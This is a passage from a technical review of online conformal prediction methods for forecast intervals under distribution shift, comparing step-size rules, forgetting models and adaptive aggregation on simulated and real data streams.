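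After 1,000 observations from the second regime, the equal-weights model's coefficients are still a third of the way back towards those of the first, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 1. The forgetting model has a memory of about 111 observations, so 300 steps after a break the old regime has only 7% of the weight.

Under gradual drift, the equal-weights method covered 83.6% of outcomes, and reweighting the scores raised coverage to 88.6%, with intervals 25% wider than the benchmark's. The forgetting model covered 89.8% and its constant-memory version 89.2%, with intervals slightly narrower than the benchmark's. When the model itself follows the drift, small updates to the threshold are enough.

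The four real streams are electricity transfers between two Australian states, the energy use of household appliances, daily rentals in a bike-sharing system and air pollution in Beijing. The table gives coverage, then width relative to the benchmark.

| Method | Electricity | Appliances | Bikes | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.0%, 1.14 | 92.0%, 1.27 | 74.0%, 1.14 | 88.3%, 1.29 |
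| Reweighted scores | 89.1%, 1.16 | 90.6%, 1.10 | 83.6%, 1.28 | 89.9%, 1.32 |
| Forgetting model | 89.3%, 0.98 | 91.1%, 1.02 | 86.2%, 1.00 | 90.0%, 1.00 |
| Constant memory | 89.9%, 0.99 | 92.9%, 1.30 | 77.3%, 0.79 | 89.4%, 1.00 |
| Benchmark | 89.7%, 1 | 91.5%, 1 | 86.7%, 1 | 91.5%, 1 |

The forgetting model stayed close to the benchmark on every stream. The constant-memory version stayed close on two but failed on the bike rentals, which have only 731 daily observations and a strong trend. Its step size there was 1% of the standard deviation of the outcomes in the training period. Over fewer than 600 online steps, it had about 70 more misses than the target allows, so its threshold rose by only about 0.7 standard deviations. A step ten times as large would have raised the threshold as much with about seven extra misses, but the threshold would have been less steady. On the appliance data,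 the constant-memory version had fewer misses than the target allows, so its threshold must have started too high and come down slowly.

Chrétien and colleagues conclude that the differences between the methods come from whether the model forgets, not from how they compute the threshold. The bike rentals are an exception, because the forgetting model and the constant-memory version use the same kind of model there but their coverage differs by nine percentage points.

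The benchmark's figures are also uncertain, because it needs so much computation that it produced only one interval every 20 steps. On the bike data, that makes at most 30 intervals, and chance alone moves the coverage of 30 intervals by about 5.5 points. Its measured coverage of 86.7% is therefore compatible with a true coverage of 90%.

The benchmark took 43 milliseconds per step on the synthetic streams and 143 to 149 on the three longer real ones. The methods that store past scores took 0.03 to 0.09 milliseconds, and the constant-memory version took about 0.01. Storing scores becomes a problem only on very long streams. Even there, a method that gives old scores less weight could discard most of them. With a memory of 111 steps, a score from 1,000 steps ago has about 0.01% of the newest score's weight.

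The result may not carry over to neural networks. The experiment uses a linear model with at most 26 inputs, which can be updated exactly with little computation, whereas a neural network has to take gradient steps and may lose what it learned about other conditions. No stream has more than 3,444 observations, so the experiment shows little about regimes that return after months, when forgetting could do harm. It also doesn't include a frozen model or combine the threshold update with an equal-weights model, so it doesn't directly test the most common form of ACI, a moving threshold on a fixed forecaster.

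In the earlier experiment by Barber and colleagues, a forgetting model run on the electricity transfers in their true order had intervals 7% narrower than those of the equal-weights method and covered 89.3% of outcomes instead of 85.2%. After a random shuffle removed the drift, the forgetting model's intervals were 4% wider than the equal-weights method's, which gives an idea of how much forgetting widens intervals when the data don't change.

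### Recomputing old scores with the current model

Updating the model makes the stored scores outdated. Barber and colleagues found that the intervals of their forgetting model covered too many outcomes for a while after each abrupt change, because the model was already accurate in the new regime but scores from the old regime still had some weight.

Most online methods compute each score once, with the model of that moment, and never revise it. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead recompute all the scores at every step:

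1. Fit a kernel ridge regression, a flexible model whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes, to the latest 250 observations.
2. For each of these observations, compute the error that the model would have made if it had never seen that observation.
3. Build the interval from these errors and the matching forecasts, at the working level that ACI sets.
4. When the outcome arrives, replace the oldest observation with the new one, and update the model and all 250 errors.

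Step 2 would normally require 250 separate fits. For this type of model, however, the error for an observation left out of the fit equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − S, where S is the weight of the observation's own outcome in its fitted value. If the outcome is 126, the fitted value 120 and S is 0.25, the error with the observation left out is 6/0.75 = 8. Jun and Ohn also update the model's matrix instead of inverting it again. Together, these shortcuts reduce the computation per step from order n⁴ to order n² for a window of n observations.

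The benefit of recomputing the errors is easiest to see after an abrupt change in a linear relation. Once half the window comes from the new regime, the fitted coefficients are about midway between the old and new ones, so the model's errors on old and new observations are similar in size. The recomputed errors then match the expected size of the next error. Scores computed only once would still include 125 small ones from before the change, which make the interval too narrow. When the whole window comes from the new regime, the model is accurate again and the recomputed errors are small. The scores computed only once now include all the large errors from the transition, which make the interval too wide.

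Jun and Ohn tested this on streams of 1,000 observations with an abrupt change at step 251. In a linear simulation, the method combined with plain ACI covered 90.5% of outcomes with an average width of 2.89 over 50 runs. The same kernel model without recomputed scores covered 95.5% with a width of 4.13. In a nonlinear simulation, coverage was 90.3% and width was 2.13 with recomputed scores, compared with 93.7% and 2.63 without them.

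Models designed to adapt to drift did no better. In the linear simulation, intervals from a set of adaptive local linear models covered 95.8% of outcomes with a width of 3.86, and those from an incremental tree with built-in drift detection covered 91.4% with a width of 6.27. On real data, including AIG's share price before and after September 2008, local coverage stayed nearly constant with recomputed scores but dropped sharply with the other methods.

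The method needs a model with a shortcut for step 2, which rules out most unmodified neural networks. The window length also has a large effect. Long windows made the intervals too wide, while short ones moved coverage away from the target. Jun and Ohn offer no automatic way to choose the length.

### Corrections built on a frozen network

Several methods for deep forecasters leave the network frozen but use more than its forecasts. Huang and Qiu take the features the network computes just before its output layer and, on validation data, train a smaller network to predict the 90% quantile of the absolute error from them. During operation, they add a correction to the predicted quantile and adjust that correction with the threshold update. The interval can therefore be wide for difficult forecasts and narrow for easy ones, and the correction only has to fix errors in the predicted quantile.

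The method was tested on 12 data sets with three deep forecasters, each predicting 96 steps ahead. Coverage was between 87.3% and 89.8% for a 90% target. The intervals were 0.6% to 20.3% narrower than those of the best competing method with at least 88% coverage. The table shows coverage and average width on five of the data sets when one part of the method is removed at a time.

| Data | Full method | Without the moving correction | Without the features |
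|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 89.3%, 1.06 | 79.5%, 0.80 | 90.5%, 1.14 |
| Solar power | 89.8%, 1.05 | 88.7%, 1.03 | 89.7%, 1.50 |
| Electricity | 89.3%, 1.05 | 86.9%, 0.99 | 89.6%, 1.10 |
| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 89.2%, 1.68 | 87.7%, 1.63 | 93.1%, 2.23 |
| Road traffic (PEMS07) | 89.6%, 1.08 | 87.8%, 1.01 | 90.1%, 1.18 |

The moving correction mainly secures coverage, and it matters more than the average suggests. On the road traffic data, removing it lowered overall coverage by less than two points, but coverage for the worst individual series fell from 80.5% to 37.5%. The features mainly make the intervals narrower. They helped most on solar power, probably because output at night is almost certain to be zero, whereas a constant threshold makes the intervals as wide at night as during the day. On the transformer data, intervals were 33% wider without the features, but some of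 that extra width went with an increase in coverage from 89.2% to 93.1%. For normal errors, that increase would require intervals 13% wider.

In *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compute the score as the distance the features would have to move for the output layer to produce the observed outcome. The method gives more weight to those of the last 100 scores whose features resemble the current ones. It keeps training these weights online, while ACI sets the working level. On five data sets, long-run coverage converged to the 90% target and the intervals were up to 88% narrower than those of ACI with ordinary scores.

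These tests ran for only about 300 online steps at most, and about 110 on the bike-sharing data. The networks had trained for only ten passes over at most 1,700 observations, and a more accurate network would leave less room for improvement. The weighting helped most on a simulated stream in which the inputs and the noise alternate between two regimes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. If that relation changed, the frozen output layer would still map features to outcomes in the old way, and the method could respond only by widening its intervals.

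Small changes to the forecast itself are a compromise between the two positions. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, argue that fine-tuning a deployed forecaster can destabilise a working system. They freeze the forecaster and train a small network that adds a correction to each forecast, with a fixed limit on the correction's size. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations is enough to correct a small, persistent bias but not a large change in level. Their intervals scale with the predicted size of the error, but the coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, so a drifting stream would still need a moving threshold.

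### Hourly corrections for data-centre load

In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an online correction on the power use of a cluster with 448 graphics processors. In mid-May 2021, the average number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350. Yao and colleagues trained their forecasters on data from March to June, validated them in July and tested them in August and September, without refitting.

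The correction shifts each quantile forecast separately. It takes the signed errors from hours in the last 14 days with similar workload conditions and adds their quantile at the same level to the forecast. If 95% of recent outcomes were at most 3 kilowatts above the 95% forecast, the new forecast rises by 3 kilowatts. The corrections change every hour and use only outcomes that have already arrived. The table gives the results for 90% intervals up to 24 hours ahead.

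| Forecaster | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 63.4% | 25.9 |
| Boosted trees with correction | 87.3% | 20.7 |
| Neural network | 87.6% | 18.6 |
| Neural network with correction | 87.8% | 20.2 |

The trees' intervals were half as wide as the neural network's, which is consistent with the trees having learned error sizes mostly from data before May. The trees forecast the change in power from its current value, so a higher level of power does not by itself bias them, and correcting the error size could fix much of the problem. This correction closed about 70% of the gap in interval score between the trees and the neural network.

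The neural network was also frozen, but its inputs covered the previous 24 hours and so reflected the current level and volatility. The correction changed the network's coverage by less than a percentage point and widened its intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts. A frozen model can therefore stay up to date if its training data include the new conditions and its inputs reflect them. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether refitting the trees in August would have worked better than correcting them. The results also come from one cluster and two months of testing.

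### Recognising an outdated model

Coverage is a poor warning sign when the threshold is being updated, because the updates keep coverage near its target even when the model is badly wrong. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a related case, in which a threshold controls the false alarms of a model that monitors a testbed. Recalibrating the 2015 model with 2017 data did not restore its performance. The paper takes this as evidence that the testbed's configuration had changed, and recommends retraining.

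For prediction intervals, growing width is the more useful sign, together with a comparison against a model fitted to recent data. In the demand example, after the noise doubles, the errors of a fresh model and the frozen model both have a standard deviation of 20, so replacing the frozen model gains nothing. After the temperature effect reverses, the standard deviation is 10 for the fresh model and 22 for the frozen one.

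The model and the correction can also be updated at different rates. In its experiments, *Local Matters* (2026) fine-tunes the forecasting models on new observations every six steps but updates the interval correction at every step. The correction then only has to compensate for changes since the last fine-tuning.

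## Step size: reacting quickly or staying steady

Every method so far has a setting that determines how much the past counts. This may be the step size of an update, the length of a moving window or the forgetting factor of a weighted fit. Giving the past more weight keeps the threshold steady, but the threshold then stays wrong for longer after a change. If the past counts for less, the threshold follows changes quickly but also moves with chance runs of hits or misses.

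### Three settings for one memory

A window of n scores weights the latest n equally and ignores the rest. A forgetting factor ρ just below 1 gives a score from k steps ago a weight of ρ^k. These weights add up to about 1/(1 − ρ), so a factor of 0.99 gives the same total weight as a window of about 100 scores.

The step size η of the threshold update also controls how quickly the effect of past outcomes fades. Suppose the scores have a density of 1 near the right threshold, so that a threshold 0.01 too low raises the miss rate by one percentage point. The next update then raises the threshold by η × 0.01 on average, which closes a share η of the gap. The effect of any past outcome is multiplied by 1 − η at each step, as it would be with a forgetting factor of ρ = 1 − η.

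ACI's ranks have a density of 1 if the stored scores resemble the current ones. For scores in other units, the step size needs converting. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, raising the 90% threshold by one megawatt lowers the miss rate by about 2.1 percentage points, so a step size of 0.05 on the density-1 scale is equivalent to 2.4 megawatts. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the largest recent score, which here is about 2.7 megawatts if "recent" means the last 100 scores.

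### Lag and noise under steady drift

Suppose the right threshold rises by δ at every step. The tracked threshold keeps up only if it also rises by δ per step on average. Since it rises by η × (miss rate − α), the miss rate settles at

miss rate = α + δ/η.

The excess δ/η is the lag, and a larger step size reduces it.

A larger step size also adds noise. Each update has a random part with variance η²α(1 − α). At a density of 1, the feedback multiplies any existing deviation by 1 − η, which reduces its variance by a fraction of about 2η. The two effects balance when the variance is ηα(1 − α)/2, and the square root of this is the standard deviation of both the threshold and the miss rate.

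The table uses α = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005. The typical error is the square root of lag² + noise², and all errors are in percentage points of coverage.

| Step size | Forgetting factor | Equivalent window | Lag | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 40 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.022 | 0.978 | 90 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 400 | 10 | 1.5 | 10.1 |

A threshold update with step size η has the same lag and the same variance from chance as a window of 2/η scores. Scores in a window of n are n/2 steps old on average, so the window's lag is δn/2, and its variance from chance is α(1 − α)/n.

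The squared error δ²/η² + ηα(1 − α)/2 is smallest when η is the cube root of 4δ²/(α(1 − α)), which is 0.022 here. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best step size is four times as large and the best achievable error doubles. A rough guess is good enough, since doubling the best step size raises the typical error by only 19% and halving it raises the error by 29%. Large mistakes are worse on the low side, where a step size ten times too small multiplies the error by 5.8, compared with about 2.6 for one ten times too large.

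### Falling thresholds and sudden jumps

The lag formula follows from the update alone, but the noise formula assumes independent scores, a constant density near the threshold and a miss rate close to α. The last assumption fails in the bottom row, where the miss rate is 20% and the noise is about 2.0 points instead of 1.5.

A hit lowers the threshold by only ηα, so the method adapts more slowly when the right threshold is falling than when it is rising. With η = 0.005 and α = 0.1, the threshold can fall by at most 0.0005 per step. If the right threshold falls at exactly this speed, coverage settles at 100%. If it falls any faster, the excess width of the intervals keeps growing.

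After an abrupt jump in the right threshold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per step, as long as the gap is small enough for the miss rate to change in proportion to it. The gap halves in 14 steps with η = 0.05 and in 139 with η = 0.005. The best step size is large just after the jump and small later, so any constant value is a compromise. If the right threshold jumps by 0.1 every 200 steps, the same average movement as before, the best constant step size is 0.024 and the typical error is 4.6 points.

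For jumps of a given size, the best step size grows with the square root of the average movement per step. Gibbs and Candès found a square root as well when they introduced ACI. They assumed that the data come from regimes that follow a Markov chain and that the scores are compared with a fixed set of past scores. If s is the average change of the right working level per step, and the miss rate responds one for one to the working level, the mean squared coverage error is at most

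s(1 + γ)/γ + γ/2,

which is smallest at γ = √(2s). For s = 0.0005, this gives a step size of 0.032. The bound is loose, because it allows a typical error of 18 points. In practice they chose γ = 0.005 because the working level then looked fairly stable but still followed the shifts. Larger values also protected against shifts, and very small ones behaved like a fixed α.

In *AdaptiveConformal*, Susmann and colleagues show the trade-off on the stream of 500 values whose standard deviation halves midway, with a coverage target of 80%. Path length is the sum of all changes in interval width from one step to the next.

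| ACI step size | Coverage | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 84.4% | 6.4 |
| 0.032 | 82.0% | 7.9 |
| 0.064 | 80.8% | 12.8 |
| 0.128 | 80.4% | 25.0 |

The ideal interval changes width once, by 0.26, so nearly all the movement in every row is noise. Judged by coverage alone, the least steady setting would look best. Steps that shrink over time reduce the noise, but *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) keeps constant steps as its default because shrinking steps are not better in general.

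### Choosing the window from the data

The best setting depends on the speed of the drift, which the user rarely knows. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, estimate the effect of the drift from the scores. For each candidate window, their method computes the threshold and the share of scores it would have covered in every shorter, more recent window. If any of these shares differs from 1 − α by more than chance explains, the excess measures how outdated the longer window is. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of this excess and an allowance for noise.

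With high probability, the resulting coverage error is at most of the order of

the minimum over n of [shift(n) + √(α(1 − α)/n) + 1/n],

up to logarithmic factors. Here shift(n) is the largest difference between the current score distribution and any distribution in the last n steps. If the last 500 scores come from one regime, the threshold is nearly as accurate as if the user had known to use exactly those 500. The guarantee requires independent scores and a model trained on separate data.

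The noise allowance in the theorem is large. For 100 scores and a 10% probability of failure it is 21 points, so with that formula the method would not respond to moderate shifts for a long time. The method also needs a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues count t thresholds and t² coverage checks at step t, or a million checks at step 1,000.

### Several step sizes at once

Aggregated ACI (AgACI), which Zaffran and colleagues proposed in 2022, runs copies of ACI with different step sizes on the same stream. It averages their lower bounds with one set of weights and their upper bounds with another, giving more weight to copies with a lower pinball loss over all past steps.

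The weights can show that a set of step sizes was badly chosen. On the 500-value stream, Susmann and colleagues first used step sizes from 0.032 to 0.256, and the weights for the interval's lower end concentrated on the smallest. When they added smaller step sizes, the path length fell from 15.1 to 6.7 and coverage rose from 81.6% to 83.6%. AgACI has no proven coverage guarantee. Regret can be bounded separately for the interval's lower and upper ends, but nobody has shown how to turn those results into a bound on coverage.

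Because AgACI adds up losses over the whole past, a step size that did badly for years has to make up the entire deficit before it regains influence. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, address this with dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI). It uses eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the last, and each step runs as follows:

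1. Average the copies' working levels, using their current weights, and issue the interval for that average.
2. When the outcome arrives, compute each copy's pinball loss on the scale of ranks.
3. Multiply each copy's weight by e^(−κ × loss), where κ sets how strongly losses count.
4. Take a small share σ of the total weight and divide it equally among the copies.
5. Update each copy's working level from its own hit or miss.

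Step 4 keeps every copy available. The recommended σ is 1/(2m), where m is the length of the period over which the user wants good performance. With m = 500, σ is 0.001, and every copy keeps at least 0.0125% of the weight. For 90% intervals, κ is then about 2.8. If the leading copy's working level is off by 0.2 and a low-weight copy's level is right, their average losses differ by about 0.02. The low-weight copy then reaches the same weight as the leading copy in about 110 steps.

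Gibbs and Candès simulated a stream with jumps, where the mean of normal outcomes alternated between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and last thirds and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle third. A fixed upper limit with 90% coverage at mean zero would cover 89% or 91% of outcomes in the outer thirds, depending on the mean, but 41% or 99.7% in the middle third. AgACI raised its step size late in the middle third and never lowered it afterwards, so its coverage errors stayed large. DtACI adjusted its step size after both changes. The two methods performed nearly identically under smooth drift, and AgACI did slightly better on a stable stream.

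DtACI's guarantee holds for every stretch of m steps. Its average loss exceeds that of the best changing sequence of working levels by at most the order of

√(log m / m) + √(V/m),

where V is the total movement of that sequence within the stretch. This describes how the error scales rather than how large it is. With all constants included, the bound is about 0.73 for 500 steps without any shift, whereas a perfect working level has a loss of 0.045. The theorem also requires a largest step size above 1, far beyond the 0.128 in the experiments.

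Exact long-run coverage is proven only if κ and σ shrink towards zero, which makes DtACI behave more like AgACI. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them unless the speed of the drift is known to be constant. They keep both values fixed and report a small bias in coverage.

### Learners that start at different times

Strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), which Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs learners that start at different times instead of learners with different step sizes. Each learner tracks a threshold and divides each step by the square root of the sum of all its past squared slopes, so it reacts quickly when new and becomes steadier with age. For 90% intervals, a miss moves the threshold by about 0.3 times the step-size parameter after 100 steps and 0.03 times after 10,000.

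SAOCP starts a new learner at every step. Each learner runs for 8 times the largest power of 2 that divides its starting step, so one that starts at step 13 runs for 8 steps and one that starts at step 64 runs for 512. At step 1,000, 35 learners are active. The issued threshold is a weighted average of their thresholds, with more weight on learners that have done better than the combined forecast since they started. After a jump, newer learners that have used only data from the new regime can get most of the weight.

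The guarantee covers windows of every length m at once, whereas DtACI's depends on a length chosen in advance. In any window, the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold for that window by at most about 15D√m, times a factor that grows slowly with the length of the stream, where D is the largest possible score. Over 100 steps this allows an excess of at least 1.5D per step, more than the largest possible loss of 0.9D, so the bound is informative only for much longer windows. The bound on long-run coverage depends on how fast the weights change and has no simple rate. The method also requires D in advance, as Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*.

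The tracker inside SAOCP, scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD), can also run alone. Its regret after t steps is at most of order D√t at every t, and its miss rate differs from α by at most order α⁻² × T^(−1/4) × log T. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the miss-rate bound takes 16 times as many observations.

### Simulations and influenza forecasts

Susmann and colleagues compared AgACI, DtACI, SF-OGD and SAOCP in two simulations. They left out plain ACI because they saw no clear way to set its step size. In the first simulation, the outcomes have correlated errors, and they refitted a random forest at every step. In the second, the forecast is always right on average, but the standard deviation of the noise jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 halfway through 500 steps, so the correct 90% threshold rises from 0.33 to 1.15. The table shows one example stream from each simulation, with a 90% target.

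| Method | Correlated errors: coverage, path length | Noise jump: coverage, path length |
|---|---|---|
| AgACI | 86.5%, 7.0 | 87.0%, 28.7 |
| DtACI | 86.5%, 11.6 | 88.0%, 40.1 |
| SF-OGD | 88.5%, 16.5 | 85.0%, 13.2 |
| SAOCP | 86.5%, 80.2 | 84.2%, 51.1 |

Across all simulated streams with correlated errors, every method came close to its target coverage, although SAOCP covered slightly too few outcomes and its interval widths fluctuated most. When the noise jumped, SF-OGD and SAOCP fell short of the target, while AgACI and DtACI did not.

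The shortfall probably comes from D. Both methods set their step size from the largest error in the first 50 observations, when the noise was still low, so their steps were too small for the second half. AgACI and DtACI work with ranks and need no such scale. Yet SF-OGD and SAOCP had lower regret in the worst window of 20 steps. Which methods are better depends on whether the user cares more about average coverage or the loss in the worst short period.

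The four methods differed less on real forecasts. Susmann and colleagues applied them to more than a dozen models' one-week-ahead forecasts of the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. They used the first season as a warm-up and evaluated six seasons up to 2016–17. Coverage was within 10 percentage points of the target for every model and method, and SF-OGD's was close to the target for all models. The intervals were similar in width, though SAOCP's were slightly narrower. SAOCP's intervals also changed the most from week to week, while those of AgACI and DtACI changed the least.

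No step-size method could correct a biased forecast. One model forecast too little illness for much of the 2011–12 season. Its intervals widened to include the outcomes, and because they were symmetric, their lower bounds became unrealistically low. Susmann and colleagues also conclude that these methods move the tuning problem to a higher level, since the user still has to set parameters that control how fast the intervals react.

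### A rule without a step size

Liu and colleagues remove the step size by treating the threshold as a bet. In investment theory, a universal portfolio spreads money over all fixed ways of dividing it between stocks, and does nearly as well as the best division in hindsight. Here there are two imaginary stocks, one that pays after a miss and one that pays after a hit. The rule starts with a wealth W of 1 and reduces to three lines:

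1. Set λ = (N + ½)/t, where N is the number of misses before step t.
2. Issue the threshold W × (λ − α)/(α(1 − α)).
3. After a miss, multiply W by λ/α. After a hit, multiply it by (1 − λ)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.1, the first threshold is 4.4. The second is 0.93 after a hit or 36 after a miss, and another miss raises the third to 306. The threshold grows by multiplication, so it can reach scores of any size after a few misses, whereas a fixed step size in the wrong units might need thousands.

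An ordinary regret bound does not guarantee coverage, as in the earlier example where a threshold of 0.4999 misses every score of 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that a bound on a stricter measure, linearised regret, does. Linearised regret replaces each difference in loss with the slope of the loss multiplied by the issued threshold minus the reference. In the example, the slope is −0.9 at every step, so the constant misses make the linearised regret against a reference of 1 grow by about 0.45 per step.

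For scores no larger than D, the miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most

ε + √(2α(1 − α)ε), where ε = [ln(1 + (1 − α)D(T + 1)) + ½ ln(π(T + 1))]/T.

With α = 0.1, D = 1 and T = 1,000, the universal-portfolio bound is 5.5 percentage points, while the threshold update with η = 0.05 has a tighter bound of 2.1 points. But if a change of units makes the scores go up to 1,000, the universal-portfolio bound rises only to 7.4 points, while the threshold update's bound exceeds 100 points and is therefore uninformative. The universal-portfolio guarantee also holds for scores that grow as a power of time.

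Coverage tends to be slightly below target, for a reason built into the rule. The threshold is negative, and the interval empty, whenever N + ½ is less than αt. Wide intervals need a large W, and W is large only after a surplus of misses. Liu and colleagues tested the rule on American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018 with a 95% target:

| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Average width | Median width |
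|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal portfolio | 93.2% | 4 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Earlier betting rule (KT) | 92.0% | 15 | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 | infinite | 12.6 |
| SF-OGD, tuned in hindsight | 94.8% | 3 | 16.4 | 13.8 |

Under the formula, a half-width of about 7 after 2,400 trading days requires about 42 more misses than the target allows, which puts the miss rate 1.8 percentage points above the target. That matches the shortfall in the table.

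The earlier betting rule is designed for a fair coin, with hits and misses equally likely, so it reacts too slowly when misses should be rare. DtACI's working level fell below zero so often that at least a tenth of its intervals were infinite. SF-OGD's intervals were 11% wider than the universal portfolio's, but with normal errors its higher coverage alone would make them about 6% wider. Liu and colleagues also varied the target coverage between 75% and 95%, and the universal portfolio gave the narrowest intervals on average at any given actual coverage. It needed no tuning, whereas SF-OGD's step size came from a search over the same data.

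### Resetting after detected drift

Liang and colleagues keep the threshold fixed while the data look stable, instead of adjusting it after every outcome. Their method, DriftOCP, divides the stream into rounds of 3 steps, then 9, then 27 and so on. The threshold for each round is the 1 − α quantile of the scores from the previous round. After each outcome, the method counts the hits in every block of steps that starts within the current round and ends at the current step. If the count in any block differs from its expected value by more than a cut-off c times the square root of the block's length, the method treats this as drift and restarts with a round of three steps. It checks blocks with different starting points because the effects of a drift that changes direction can cancel out over the whole round.

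Liang and colleagues measure performance as the sum, over all steps, of the gap between the actual probability of coverage and 1 − α. For independent data and a model trained in advance, this sum is at most of the order of

- √((N + 1)T) if the score distribution changes abruptly N times,
- √T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it changes gradually,

up to logarithmic factors. K is the total change in the score distribution, added up over all steps. They also prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do better in the worst case, apart from those factors.

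If the distribution changes by δ at each step, K is δT, and the second formula gives an average gap per step of order δ^(1/3). This is the same order as the error of the best constant step size in the drift calculation. A more elaborate method can therefore find the right memory length automatically, but it still has to trade lag against noise.

In simulations of 10,000 steps with a frozen random forest, the best step size for the threshold update depended on how the data changed. The four streams had abrupt noise changes, a drifting mean, growing noise or no change. The drifting mean rose by 0.002 per step. Once the resulting bias dominates the forest's errors, the lag formula gives a miss rate above the target by 20 percentage points for η = 0.01, 2 for η = 0.1 and 0.4 for η = 0.5. On the stable stream, large steps only added fluctuation. DriftOCP came close to the best step size in all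 four cases.

The cut-off c now decides how quickly the method reacts. The theorem sets it at 24√(log 4t), where t is the step at which the round began. For a round that starts at step 1,000, c is about 69, and the method would need about 5,900 consecutive misses to reach it. Liang and colleagues used 4 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, the method then detects a complete failure after 20 misses in a row, a fall in coverage to 50% after about 100 steps, and a fall to 80% after about 1,600, unless a new round corrects the threshold first. Each reset also has a drawback, because the first threshold that uses new data is the largest of three scores, which on average covers only 75% of the next nine outcomes.

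## What kind of coverage can be kept steady, and at what cost

Choosing a step size also means choosing which kind of coverage to keep steady. Instantaneous coverage is the probability, given everything observed so far, that the next interval contains the next outcome. Local coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals over a short window, and long-run coverage is that share over the whole stream. A method can meet its long-run target and still miss the other two, and strictly enforcing long-run coverage can make instantaneous coverage less accurate.

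### One stream, three kinds of coverage

Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,000 hourly outcomes and its point forecast is always the true mean. The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt for the first 800 hours and 3 megawatts for the last 200. The interval is always the forecast plus or minus 2.37 megawatts. About 14 outcomes fall outside it in the first 800 hours and 86 in the last 200, so long-run coverage matches the 90% target.

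Instantaneous coverage is 98% in every calm hour and 57% in every turbulent one, so it is never close to 90%. Local coverage also fails, because an average turbulent day has ten misses in 24 hours, while most calm days have none.

In the extreme case, every interval is either empty or infinite, and so useless. If each is infinite with probability 0.9, expected long-run coverage is 90% on any stream, but instantaneous coverage is on average 18 percentage points away from that target. Liang and colleagues show that expected long-run coverage is never further from the target than instantaneous coverage is on average, so accurate instantaneous coverage guarantees accurate expected long-run coverage.

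Even when instantaneous coverage is correct, coverage varies from window to window. Suppose an ideal forecaster knows the distribution and covers each hourly outcome with probability exactly 90%. If its misses are independent, 44% of its 24-hour windows contain three or more misses, which puts their coverage below 90%. Over 1,000 outcomes, its coverage typically differs from 90% by about one point. A method with steadier coverage than this must be compensating for its past misses.

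### Steps that shrink over time

The threshold update with a constant step size compensates in this way even when the data's distribution never changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that on independent data from one distribution, the update's instantaneous coverage keeps returning to values near 0% and near 100%.

With a step size of 0.05 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, three misses in a row raise the threshold from 0.9 to above 1, and the interval then contains every possible outcome. Coverage reaches 0% only if the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0, which takes 180 hits in a row. The chance of that is about 10^(−85).

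The noise formula for a constant step and the telescoping sum together show what the method gains and loses compared with the ideal forecaster.

| Method | Typical error of instantaneous coverage | Typical error of coverage over 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant step of 0.05 | 4.7 points | 0.13 points |
| Ideal forecaster | 0 | 0.95 points |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled collection of images. Coverage over a rolling window of 1,000 time steps varied less with a constant step size than with a shrinking one. With a shrinking step size, it fluctuated no more than the coverage of a fixed threshold chosen with hindsight. Instantaneous coverage, which they estimated from held-out data, was much steadier with a shrinking step size.

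Their step sizes follow the formula

η_t = c × t^(−(1−β)),

where c is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1 the step is constant, and a smaller β makes it shrink faster. If β is below 1/2 and the data are stable, the threshold converges to the correct one and instantaneous coverage converges to the target. This also holds when the model itself keeps learning, provided that the model converges.

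Long-run coverage still reaches its target on every stream, but more slowly than with a constant step. For scores between 0 and 1 and c = 1, the gap between actual and target coverage after T steps is at most 2 × T^(−β). With β = 0.4, the value used in the paper's experiments, this bound is 5 percentage points after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.2 for a constant step of 0.05.

The threshold also reacts more slowly to a shift as time goes on, like a quantile model with shrinking steps. After 10,000 steps with β = 0.4, the threshold needs about 84 misses to follow a rise of 0.3 and about 750 hits to follow a fall of the same size.

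Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also tested a version that resets the step size after 10 misses or 30 hits in a row. Their bound on long-run coverage allows these resets if they are rare and the steps do not become too small between them. The table gives averages over about 3,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, with a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Coverage | Infinite intervals | Variance of the threshold, relative to that of the scores |
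|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.58 |
| Shrinking steps | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.32 |
| Shrinking steps with resets | 88.5% | 0.5% | 1.14 |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 3.7% | 4.11 |

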